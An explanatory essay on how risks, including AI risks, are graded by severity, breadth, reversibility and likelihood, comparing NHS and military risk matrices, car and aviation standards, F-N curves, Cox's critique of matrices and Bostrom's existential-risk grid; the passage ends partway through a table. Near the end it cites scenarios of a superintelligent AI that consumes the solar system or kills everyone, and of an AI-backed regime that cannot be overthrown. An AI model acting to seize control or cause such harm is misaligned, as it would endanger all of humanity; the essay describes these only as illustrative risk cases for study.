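# Grading AI risks by severity, scale, breadth and reversibility

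## What is being measured when a risk is called severe?

Severity grading sorts possible harms by how bad they would be. Hospitals grade medical errors and engineers grade equipment failures. Governments, researchers and developers now grade the harms of artificial intelligence (AI), which range from a wrongly refused loan to, on some accounts, human extinction. The AI schemes take most of their vocabulary from older fields, which use the same few words in different senses, so the schemes are hard to understand until those senses are distinguished.

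The simplest reason to grade risks is to rank them. A regulator with a limited budget has to decide which harm to work on first, and the number of possible policy combinations grows quickly. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used ratings of harm to compare policy packages for addressing three harms of AI in the media. For political manipulation alone, they had 31 candidate measures, which make just over two billion possible packages.

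Grades also determine what organizations must do about a risk. Under the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), how elaborate a company's safeguards must be depends mainly on the severity of the harm it could do. A minerals trader with fewer than ten staff that buys from a conflict zone therefore needs stronger checks than its size would suggest. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has a five-point scale on which risks graded 4 or 5 are unacceptable and must be reduced, while those graded 1 require no action.

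### Severity and likelihood

Severity is how bad an outcome is if it happens, likelihood is how probable it is within a stated period, and risk combines the two. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), Perset and Aranda (2024) note that the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. Having more people nearby makes an explosion worse but no more likely, so the increase in risk comes entirely from severity.

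A grade that combines severity with likelihood does not show how severe the harm is. The NHS scale comes from a risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a standard for health and care records. The matrix is a table that turns a severity class and a likelihood level into one risk grade. It gives grade 3 both to a trivial harm that is almost certain to happen and to a harm that kills several patients but has a negligible chance of happening. Someone who sees only the grade cannot tell which of these harms to prepare for.

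People often have to judge likelihood from incomplete evidence, especially for new technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gives the example of an empty cave. The cave is unsafe, in the sense that matters for decisions, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Severity can require the same kind of judgement, because an event may do much less harm than it could have done.

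Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to triage arriving patients, and a fault sends some urgent cases to the back of the queue. If a nurse notices within minutes and nobody is harmed, the actual severity is zero. The potential severity, meaning the harm the event could credibly have done, might be several deaths. Perset and Aranda base their draft definitions on this difference. An "AI incident" has led to harm, and an "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards.

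### The parts of severity

Several things can make an outcome worse. Intensity is how badly it harms each affected person or thing. Breadth is how many people, organisations or places it affects. Duration is how long the harm lasts if nobody acts to end it. Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how fully, and how much money and effort that would take. Scale is the total harm, which combines intensity and breadth and is counted in deaths, money or some other unit.

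The triage fault shows how each of these affects a grade. The NHS matrix has five severity classes: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. To choose one, an assessor asks how bad the injury is, whether the patient is expected to recover in the short term, and whether the harm affects one patient or several.

| What the triage fault does | What has changed | NHS severity class |
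|---|---|---|
| Ten patients suffer a minor injury and soon recover | Starting case | Significant |
| One patient suffers the same | Less breadth | Minor |
| A million patients suffer the same | More breadth | Significant |
| Ten patients suffer a minor injury and recover slowly | More duration | Considerable |
| Ten patients suffer a severe injury and soon recover | More intensity | Major |
| Ten patients suffer a severe injury and recover slowly | More intensity and duration | Catastrophic |
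| Ten patients suffer permanent, life-changing incapacity | More intensity, and no recovery | Catastrophic |
| Ten patients die | Most intensity, and no recovery | Catastrophic |

Breadth has little effect here. The matrix has only two settings for the number of patients, "single" and "multiple", so going from one patient to ten raises the class by one step, but going from ten to a million does not raise it at all. That may be good enough for a mistake on one ward, but it is a poor fit for software that every hospital in a country might run at once, where an assessor would mostly want to know whether a fault could affect ten patients or a million.

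Intensity counts for more, because replacing minor injuries with severe ones raises the starting case by two classes. Slow recovery raises it by one. The NHS matrix accounts for duration only through that question about recovery, but some schemes grade it separately. VAHI's *Clinical incident severity rating (ISR)* (2025), guidance from the health information agency of Victoria, Australia, bases its rating on the level of harm, then the duration of harm, then the level of care the patient needed, although in some cases the level of harm alone determines the rating.

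Two of the rows, a severe injury that heals slowly and an incapacity that never heals, share a class in the NHS matrix even though only the injury is reversible. *What do we mean by moderate or servere harm?*, from Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board in north Wales, separates such cases. It grades the harm as moderate if a patient reacts badly to a drug and recovers after four or more days in hospital, and as severe if the same mistake leaves the patient with brain damage. The two grades differ only in whether the harm is permanent. The same two patients can therefore fall into one class under the NHS matrix and two under the health board's definitions.

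The dimensions are also harder to change one at a time than the table suggests. Compare a fault that delays care for a day with one that delays it until some patients die. The longer fault also affects more patients (breadth), each of them deteriorates further (intensity), and nobody can reverse the deaths. Duration, as defined above, measures how long the patients stay harmed, not how long the tool stays faulty. The two can differ greatly, since a fault that lasts an hour can leave someone disabled for life.

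Scale, the total, is a different kind of thing from the rest because it comes from addition. If h₁ is the harm to the first person, h₂ the harm to the second and so on, then for n people

scale = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

and where everyone suffers equally this is simply intensity times breadth. Take lost days of healthy life as the unit. A million patients who each lose one day lose a million days between them. Ten patients who die with forty years ahead of them lose about 146,000 days. By this count the million short illnesses are nearly seven times the larger harm, yet in the NHS matrix minor injuries to a million people are "significant" and ten deaths are "catastrophic".

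Both orderings are arithmetically correct. When harms are added up, small harms to many people can outweigh a few deaths, which many people find unacceptable. Under a severity class that depends mainly on the worst injury, small harms can never outweigh deaths, however many people are affected, and that also seems wrong once the numbers are large enough. Anyone who picks a scale is therefore choosing between these positions, perhaps without noticing.

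### Classes, quantities and anchors

A severity class shows only how a risk ranks against risks in other classes. Class 4 is worse than class 2, but that doesn't mean it is twice as bad. Deaths, money and lost days, by contrast, are quantities that an assessor can add, average and double. In their review of more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments, Perset and Aranda list severity levels expressed in words ("minor, major, critical"), numbers and letters. Numbers used as class labels carry no more information than letters, but people are more likely to do arithmetic with them.

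Barnett and colleagues openly do arithmetic with their ratings. Their raters scored short scenarios from 1 to 5 for severity and for breadth, the number of people affected. A policy's harm score is the fall in the severity rating times 0.65 plus the fall in the breadth rating times 0.35. A policy that lowered severity by two points and breadth by one would score 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.65, before some rescaling. This method assumes that a drop from 5 to 4 counts exactly as much as a drop from 2 to 1, though the raters never said so. Survey researchers often make this assumption, and it may do little damage in a rough first sorting of policies. It would do more damage if a rating of 5 covered everything from a bad recession to the end of civilisation.

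An anchor is a number or example that fixes what a severity class means, so that assessors can't interpret it however they like. The word "catastrophic" has no anchor by itself. Defining it as "the death of more than one patient" provides one, because two strangers could apply that definition to the same event and agree.

The scenario ratings give some idea of what happens when a severity scale has no anchors. Six or seven members of the public rated each of 234 scenarios for severity, breadth and plausibility, with severity running from "Not Severe" to "Extremely Severe". Agreement between raters averaged 0.07, where a value near 1 would have meant that they largely agreed. Barnett and colleagues attributed this to the subjectivity of the ratings. They did not test a version with anchors, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement anchors would have removed, though probably not all of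 it, since people also differ about what matters.

Where anchors are numbers, designers often space them by factors of ten, such as 1, 10 and 100 deaths. One reason is that a few classes can then cover a wide range. If class 1 covers 1 to 9 deaths, class 2 covers 10 to 99, and each later class starts ten times higher, ten classes are enough for every event up to the death of everyone alive. With equal steps of a thousand deaths, the scale would need more than eight million classes. The other reason is that forecasts of harm are imprecise. Before a disaster, hardly anyone can say whether it would kill 300 people or 500, but it is sometimes possible to say that it would kill hundreds and not tens of thousands, which is all the precision that tenfold classes require.

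The drawback is that the class numbers greatly understate the differences between events. On the ladder just described, a class 4 event kills at least ten times as many people as a class 2 event, and could kill almost a thousand times as many. Averaging the class numbers is misleading for the same reason. If one event kills a single person (class 1) and another kills a million (class 7), the average class is 4, which corresponds to a few thousand deaths. But the average number of deaths is about 500,000, which belongs in class 6.

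### One word, several meanings

These terms have no standard definitions. In the United Nations guide, "scale" means how grave the harm is and "scope" means how many people it affects. If the triage fault kills ten patients, a human rights officer could correctly report a harm of great scale and narrow scope, but a reader who takes "scale" in its everyday sense would think the fault had harmed many people.

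Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) also uses "scope" for the size of the group at risk. It uses "intensity" for how badly each member would be affected, which Bostrom had renamed "severity" by 2013. In most other schemes, "severity" means the badness of the outcome as a whole. The meaning of "magnitude" varies even more. In Bostrom's 2002 paper it covers scope, intensity and probability together, while for Barnett and colleagues it is only the number of people affected, from "a small number of people" up to a majority of society. In Perset and Aranda's list of the dimensions of harm, "scope" means the type of thing harmed, such as an individual, an institution or the environment, rather than the size of the group.

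| Meaning | United Nations | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Barnett and colleagues | Perset and Aranda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How badly it harms each one (intensity) | "scale" | "intensity" | "severity" | "severity" | no separate term |
| How many it affects (breadth) | "scope" | "scope" | "scope" | "magnitude" | "geographic scale" (area, not headcount) |
| Whether anyone can undo it (reversibility) | "irremediability" | no separate term | no separate term | no separate term | "reversibility" |
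| How probable it is (likelihood) | "probability" | "probability" | "probability" | "plausibility" (roughly) | "probability" |

A source can leave a gap in the table and still cover the missing factor under another term. Bostrom has no separate word for reversibility, but his 2002 paper treats whether the victims can recover as part of "intensity". Perset and Aranda list reversibility separately from "level of severity", whereas the United Nations counts it among the things that can make a harm severe. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about the triage fault, including that the damage is permanent, and still grade its severity differently because only one of them had counted the permanence.

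## How do safety engineers grade severity and combine it with likelihood?

Dozens of contractors may work on one military aircraft, and nobody could compare their reports if each defined a "critical" failure differently. Large customers therefore write the definitions into the contract. One widely copied set comes from the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), which covers defence systems, both hardware and software, from design to disposal. For each possible accident, or "mishap", an assessor picks one of four severity categories, numbered from 1 (most severe) to 4.

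| Severity class | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| 3, Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
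| 4, Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Minimal impact | Less than $100,000 |

Meeting one criterion is enough. A crash that destroys a $12 million aircraft without hurting anyone is Catastrophic, and so is an electric shock that kills one technician.

This edition replaced the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000). Rodriguez's conference slides, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), list changes including higher dollar thresholds and a definition of "severity", which the older edition lacked. The latest revision is Change 1 of September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). According to Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023), Change 1 mainly added harm to civilians to the matters that designers must consider. The changes listed there do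 not include any to the severity classes. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, if the department's standardization council approved.

The table explicitly considers reversibility only for environmental damage. A fuel leak that ruins a wetland for good is Catastrophic, while equally significant damage from which the wetland recovers is Critical. For harm to people, the closest term is "permanent", which applies only to disability. The table makes no similar distinction for financial losses, so a $5 million loss is Critical whether the damage can be fully repaired or the loss is a unique archive that nobody can rebuild.

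Breadth matters only at the threshold of three people in hospital. A mishap that puts two people in hospital is Marginal if both recover fully, and a third patient makes it Critical. One death is enough for the top class, which has no upper limit, so one death and a million deaths get the same grade. This is harmless for a truck or a radar set, because neither could plausibly kill a million people, but it becomes a problem when someone applies the four classes to a technology whose accidents could be far larger.

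### The risk matrix

The assessor next picks a likelihood level. The standard describes the levels in words, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", and an optional appendix adds numbers. The numbers are probabilities over a stated exposure, such as the life of one vehicle, a year of service or a number of flight hours. The assessor then uses the matrix to combine severity and likelihood into one of four risk grades.

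| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

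A sixth level, "Eliminated", is only for hazards that engineers have removed. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to this level.

A mishap that would kill someone but has less than a one in a million chance of happening is Catastrophic and Improbable, so its grade is Medium. A mishap that would keep a worker off work for a few days, with a chance of 1 in 10,000, is Marginal and Remote, which is also Medium. Eight of the twenty cells have this grade, including the one for trivial injuries that happen all the time.

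The grade determines who may accept the risk. According to the slides by Rodriguez, the military branch's acquisition executive decides whether to accept High risks, a program executive office decides on Serious ones, and the program manager can accept Medium or Low ones. The people who will use the system must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but their agreement isn't required for a Medium one. The program manager can therefore accept both the improbable death and the remote sick leave.

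A much worse mishap could also be rated Medium, because the Catastrophic class has no upper limit on severity and the Improbable level has no lower limit on probability. For example, a mishap that would kill a million people is Medium if its chance of happening is one in two million per exposure. It would cause half a death per exposure on average, while the Remote mishap that leads to sick leave would cause one injury in 10,000 exposures.

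The Department of Defense advises against relying only on warnings, procedures, training and protective equipment for Catastrophic and Critical mishaps, regardless of their likelihood. But this advice is the same whether a mishap would kill one person or a million.

Many industries, including shipping and offshore oil, use some version of this table, and Wisakanto and colleagues have drawn up a risk-level table for AI. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence, reproduces several such tables. An older British defence standard has risk classes from A to D and an extra likelihood level, "Incredible", below "Improbable". A catastrophic accident is in class C at either of these levels, and a marginal accident rated "Remote" is also in class C. The extra level therefore does not separate the catastrophic accident from the marginal one.

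### Which outcome gets the grade

A matrix takes one severity and one likelihood, but the same fault can have many outcomes. Safety engineers commonly grade the worst credible outcome, meaning the worst that could realistically happen. This is close to the potential severity of an event that has already happened. The MOD guidance gives the example of a fire, which may harm nobody or kill several people, and says it can be difficult to choose which combination of likelihood and consequence to put in the matrix.

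The choice can change the grade by two steps. Suppose 2 in 100 vehicles of some type catch fire during their service lives. Of these fires, 90% do trivial damage, 9% injure someone badly enough to miss work, and 1% kill the driver.

| What the assessor combines | Likelihood | Position in the matrix | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial damage, chance of a trivial fire | 18 in 1,000 | Negligible, Probable | Medium |
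| Lost work days, chance of such a fire | 1.8 in 1,000 | Marginal, Occasional | Medium |
| Death, chance of a fatal fire | 0.2 in 1,000 | Catastrophic, Remote | Serious |
| Death, chance of any fire | 20 in 1,000 | Catastrophic, Probable | High |

The last row is a mistake because it combines the severity of the rarest fires with the likelihood of all fires. The other rows are all true of the vehicle. If we grade the worst credible outcome, we grade the fatal fire, and the result is Serious.

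Deciding which outcomes are "credible" takes judgement, though. Engineers can consult decades of records on vehicle fires, but a new technology has few records or none, and they can easily start treating an outcome as credible only if it has happened before. They then leave other outcomes out of the matrix entirely, rather than giving them a low grade.

Assessors can also change the grade by dividing up a hazard, which the MOD guidance calls "accident splitting". Suppose a hazard has a 2 in a million chance of killing someone, which makes it Catastrophic, Remote and therefore Serious. If an analyst lists it as three accidents with different causes, each has a chance of about 0.7 in a million and is graded Medium, although the total risk is unchanged. The guidance also warns that experts who know the matrix may bias their estimates, deliberately or not, towards a grade that attracts less scrutiny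 from managers.

### Software, where likelihood is hardest to estimate

MIL-STD-882E has a second matrix for software that leaves out likelihood, because the likelihood of a software failure is much harder to estimate than that of a mechanical one. Engineers can measure how fast metal parts wear out, but a software error is present from the start and causes harm whenever certain inputs occur. The matrix combines the severity class with the software's degree of control, which depends on how autonomous it is, how much authority it has over the system, and whether anything else would catch its mistakes. Software that can fire a weapon by itself ranks above software that only advises an operator, although a wrong output from either could kill someone.

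The result is a "software criticality index", which sets how thoroughly engineers must design, analyse and test the software. An index of 1 requires the most work, but the Department of Defense cautions that it does not mean the design is unacceptable. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, lists artificial intelligence and autonomy among the hazard sources that assessors must consider under the standard. The software matrix seems to suit AI systems better, because assessors can usually find out how much control a system has, even when nobody can estimate the probability of its next serious mistake.

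### Cars and aircraft

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades severity by injury: S0 is no injury, S1 is light or moderate injury, S2 is severe injury that the victim will probably survive, and S3 is injury that kills or may well kill. The assessor combines severity with two other ratings. Exposure, usually rated from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, rated from C1 to C3, is how likely it is that the driver or someone else could avoid the harm.

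The three ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Adding the three digits is a shortcut for reading the standard's table. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. If the steering could suddenly lock at motorway speed, the fault would rate S3, E4 and C3, for a total of 10 and level D. If nearly every driver could recover from it, controllability would be C1 instead, for a total of 8 and level B.

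This sum doesn't include the probability that the part fails. Instead, the resulting level sets a design requirement for that probability. For level D, the target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The sum also leaves out the number of people killed, so a crash that kills one driver and a crash that kills forty bus passengers are both S3. Fleet size doesn't affect the level either, so the same programming error gets the same level whether the maker has installed it in ten test cars or a million family cars.

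Aviation rules give severity a larger role. American and European regulators classify the possible failures of a large passenger aircraft by their effect and set a maximum allowed probability for each severity class.

| Severity class | Effect of the failure | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
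| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Accident records once suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with failures of onboard systems causing about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, divided the allowed rate equally among them, and got one in a billion per flight hour for each.

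No manufacturer can test for this directly, because one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups. Because such calculations can be wrong, the rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. Aviation treats software as the US military does. The more severe the failure a programming error could cause, the more rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the code, and nobody has to estimate the probability of such an error.

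In the military matrix, a low enough likelihood brings a catastrophic mishap down to Medium, where a program manager can accept it. In aviation, the severity class sets a likelihood target, and the manufacturer has to show that the design meets it. The arithmetic is similar, but an aircraft maker without good evidence about a catastrophic failure cannot get the aircraft certified, while a weapons assessor without good evidence can still write "Improbable". The aviation scheme shares the weakness of an open-ended top class with the others, so the loss of an aircraft with 20 people on board has the same one-in-a-billion limit as the loss of one with 500.

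### F-N curves

Engineers in the chemical and nuclear industries have had to consider breadth directly because an explosion or a leak can reach a whole town. Individual risk, the yearly risk to one person, does not measure breadth. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that two events can carry the same individual risk even if one harms a single person and the other kills more than 100.

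Suppose two plants each have 100 people living nearby. At plant A, small accidents kill one resident at a time, about once in 1,000 years. At plant B, the only danger is an explosion that would kill all 100, about once in 100,000 years. Each resident near either plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by an accident there in a given year. The expected number of deaths is also the same for both plants, at 0.001 a year.

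An F-N curve plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. To draw one, an engineer lists the possible accidents with their death tolls and adds up their frequencies, starting with the worst. Suppose a site could have an accident that kills 200 people once in 100,000 years, one that kills 20 once in 10,000 years, and one that kills 3 once in 1,000 years. The yearly frequency of accidents with 200 or more deaths is then 0.00001. For 20 or more it is 0.00011, because the larger accident counts as well, and for 3 or more it is 0.00111. Both axes normally use tenfold steps, so the curve can cover accidents of very different sizes. It doesn't sort them into classes, so the largest accidents aren't lumped together in a top class.

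A regulator can then draw a limit on the same graph. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes one point on such a limit. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after the operators had made improvements.

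To judge an accident that would kill 10 people or 1,000, a regulator has to extend the point into a line, and must choose how steep to make it. The general form is

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

where C sets the height of the line. On a graph with tenfold steps this is a straight line with a slope of −a. With a slope of −1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2 it must be a hundred times rarer. If both lines go through the British point, C is 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

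| Deaths (N or more) | Highest tolerable frequency, slope −1 | Highest tolerable frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 100 years | Once in 2 years |
| 10 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 200 years |
| 50 | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 20,000 years |
| 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 2 million years |
| 1,000,000 | Once in 100 million years | Once in 2 trillion years |

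With a slope of −1, both imaginary plants are ten times safer than the limit, so the regulator would treat them alike. With a slope of −2, plant A is 500 times safer than the limit and plant B only five times. A slope of −1 makes one disaster with 100 deaths equivalent to 100 accidents with one death each. With a slope of −2, the disaster counts as much worse than the separate accidents, an attitude that risk specialists call scale aversion.

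Expected deaths follow the same pattern. On a site whose risks lie exactly along the line with a slope of −1, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people cause an average of about 0.023 deaths a year, and so do accidents in each larger tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000. With a slope of −2, each range contributes a tenth as much as the range below it, and the largest accidents have to be so rare that they hardly affect the total.

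Dutch guidelines for housing near hazardous plants have used a slope of −2. In Britain, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed −1 for judging major-hazard sites. It noted that recent research had questioned scale aversion, and it told inspectors to rely mainly on expected deaths per year. It also said that HSE did not, at that time, force companies to reduce a risk purely because of the number of people it could kill at once.

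The argument for −1 is that a death is no worse for the victim or the family because others died the same day. The stronger argument for −2 is that very large accidents do damage that a count of deaths leaves out. A town that loses 1% of its people can still bury them, look after the injured and rebuild, but a town that loses half may not be able to. This matters little when comparing 5 deaths with 50, but a great deal for accidents on the scale of a country. The more usual argument for −2 is that the public reacts more strongly to disasters, which is true but may not be a good reason to spend more on preventing them.

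The bottom row of the table is not a standard for such accidents. HSE warned that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. It also held that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. A sloping line cannot represent that view, because it always reaches some frequency at which the accident becomes tolerable.

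### Cox's critique of risk matrices

F-N curves require estimates of frequency and death toll for every accident on the list. Most organizations lack these estimates and use a matrix instead. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found serious mathematical faults in these tables. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices, summarizes the main ones. By Cox's figures, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give identical grades to very different risks, or a higher grade to the smaller of two risks.

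The first problem is that a single cell can cover a wide range of risk. If the classes on both axes go up by factors of ten, the risk can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell, according to the MOD guidance. The range can be even wider in MIL-STD-882E, where the Remote level alone runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss (loss times likelihood) from a Critical, Remote mishap could be $1 ($1 million times 1 in a million) or nearly $10,000 (almost $10 million times almost 1 in 1,000).

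Cells this large also produce reversed rankings. Here are two pairs of risks, graded with the standard's own numbers.

| Harm | Likelihood | Position in the matrix | Grade | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million loss | 2 in a million | Catastrophic, Remote | Serious | $20 |
| $9 million loss | 900 in a million | Critical, Remote | Medium | $8,100 |
| One death | 2 in a million | Catastrophic, Remote | Serious | 0.000002 deaths |
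| One million deaths | 0.9 in a million | Catastrophic, Improbable | Medium | 0.9 deaths |

The $10 million loss gets the higher grade although its expected cost is about 400 times smaller. It only just reaches the Catastrophic class and is near the bottom of the Remote level, while the $9 million loss just misses that class and is near the top of the same level. Similarly, one death at a likelihood of 2 in a million gets a higher grade than a million deaths at 0.9 in a million, although the expected number of deaths is 450,000 times smaller. The two likelihoods are practically the same, and no one could tell them apart in advance, but they fall on different sides of a boundary. The number of deaths doesn't affect the grade because both outcomes are Catastrophic. Since the top class is open-ended, such an error can be arbitrarily large.

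Cox also found that a matrix can be worse than guessing. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that this can happen when likelihood tends to fall as severity rises, which it describes as quite common. For example, suppose severity and likelihood are each scored from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as high. A risk is rated High if both scores are high, Medium if one is, and Low if neither is. Suppose also that the two scores always add up to 0.75, so more severe hazards are less likely.

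A hazard with severity 0.65 and likelihood 0.10 is rated Medium, and the product of its scores is 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.40 and likelihood 0.35 is rated Low, but its product is 0.14, more than twice as large. The matrix gets the order wrong for every pair of Medium and Low hazards if each hazard's two scores add up to 0.75, as they do here. Each Medium hazard then has one score above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its product is less than 0.125. Each Low hazard has both scores between 0.25 and 0.5, so its product is at least 0.125. Ranking these hazards with the matrix is therefore less accurate than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

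The example is simpler than any real set of hazards, so it shows only that the problem can occur. But a list of AI risks that runs from wrongly refused loans to human extinction roughly resembles it, because the mild harms happen every day and the extreme ones may never happen.

### What a matrix is good for

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reported that more and more scientists, engineers and managers were siding with Cox. It also said that matrices remain popular because they are simple, their traffic-light colours are easy to understand, and people can use them with little or no data.

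Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what follows from it. Talbot objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor example, and values matrices for getting quick results from workshops and presenting data. The MOD guidance makes a more careful case for matrices as a way to prioritise work rather than measure risk. It recommends using one early in a project as a coarse sift to direct attention to the most significant issues, and later to decide which level of management should review each issue. It accepts that matrices are not effective for understanding absolute risk, and that they do not show total risk because they take issues one at a time.

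This defense addresses the complaint about coarse cells, since a rough sift does not need to distinguish $1 from $10,000. It addresses the complaint about reversals less well, because a reversed ranking puts risks in the wrong order, and defenders say a matrix is for putting risks in order.

How much this matters depends on where the reversals occur. Cox's minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every risk with the top grade should be larger than every risk with the bottom grade. MIL-STD-882E meets this requirement for financial losses. The smallest expected loss that can be graded High is $10,000 (a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million), while the largest that can be graded Low is just under $1,000. A manager can therefore reasonably start with the High risks and leave the Low ones until last. The reversals involve the middle grades, Serious and Medium, which take up twelve of the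 twenty cells.

Some designs do better there, such as the International Maritime Organization's matrix for ships, which is one of those in the MOD guidance. It gives each severity class and each likelihood level an index number and adds the two. A remote catastrophe scores 3 + 4 = 7, and a reasonably probable accident of moderate severity scores 5 + 2 = 7. Both axes rise in tenfold steps, so the index numbers are in effect logarithms, and adding them is the same as multiplying likelihood by severity. Adding class numbers is therefore legitimate here, although averaging them usually isn't. A risk can still be larger than one that scores a point higher, but only by up to a factor of ten. This holds only while every class has an upper limit, so accidents far beyond the start of the top class are as badly misplaced as before.

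For those accidents, the MOD guidance advises against using a matrix as the only technique. It says a matrix can help pick out complex or high-consequence issues, but they need closer study by other means as well. If assessors follow this advice, they will examine a possible accident with a million deaths using other techniques once they notice it, and its Medium grade will hardly matter. But they have to notice it themselves, because a matrix like MIL-STD-882E's puts it in the same cell as an improbable accident that would kill one person.

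## How do scholars of existential risk grade scope and severity?

Researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's entire future, constantly have to distinguish one enormous disaster from another. Engineers seldom do, because few machines could cause one. Many of these researchers start from a grid that Bostrom published in 2002. It divides severity into breadth, which Bostrom calls "scope", and intensity, and has no axis for likelihood.

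| Breadth | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

Victims of an endurable harm can recover from it or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm destroys them, or permanently cripples them so badly that they can no longer have the sort of life they wanted. For one person that could mean death, severe brain damage or a life sentence in prison. For humanity it means an existential risk, which Bostrom defines as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One example in his 2002 paper is a badly programmed AI system, far more intelligent than any human, that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator.

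The cell a risk belongs in depends on whose fate the assessor considers. A world war without nuclear weapons is endurable for humanity, which would eventually recover, but terminal for many individuals and possibly for a persecuted people. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the bombed cities without being an existential risk.

Bostrom treats likelihood as a third dimension, which a user can add to the grid as another axis. As with the empty cave, likelihood depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time. Because likelihood has its own axis, an unlikely catastrophe cannot fall into the same class as a few days off work, as it can in the military matrix.

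### Adding later generations

Ageing is hard to place on the 2002 grid. It kills people everywhere, so it seems global and terminal, but it is not causing humanity to die out. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) suspects that this is why the grid changed. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) added a fourth level of breadth, "trans-generational", for harms to everyone alive and to all the generations that could follow. They moved existential risks up to this row and left ageing in the global one, with a question mark. They also added a mild level of intensity, "imperceptible", such as the loss of one hair.

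In 2013 Bostrom split the top row in two. "Trans-generational" now covers harms that affect humanity for numerous generations, and "pan-generational" covers those that affect all or almost all future generations. A dark age that lasts 500 years and then ends is therefore trans-generational. He also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which means much the same.

The table below fills the 2013 grid with AI examples. The refused loan, car crash, power cut, mass unemployment and permanent regime are based on *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that reprints the grid. The superintelligence example is Bostrom's, and the rest are hypothetical.

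| Breadth | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | A faulty backup system erases the last recording of a forgotten song | An automated fishing fleet wipes out several food species | A superintelligence kills everyone, or nobody can ever overthrow a regime that rules the world with AI |
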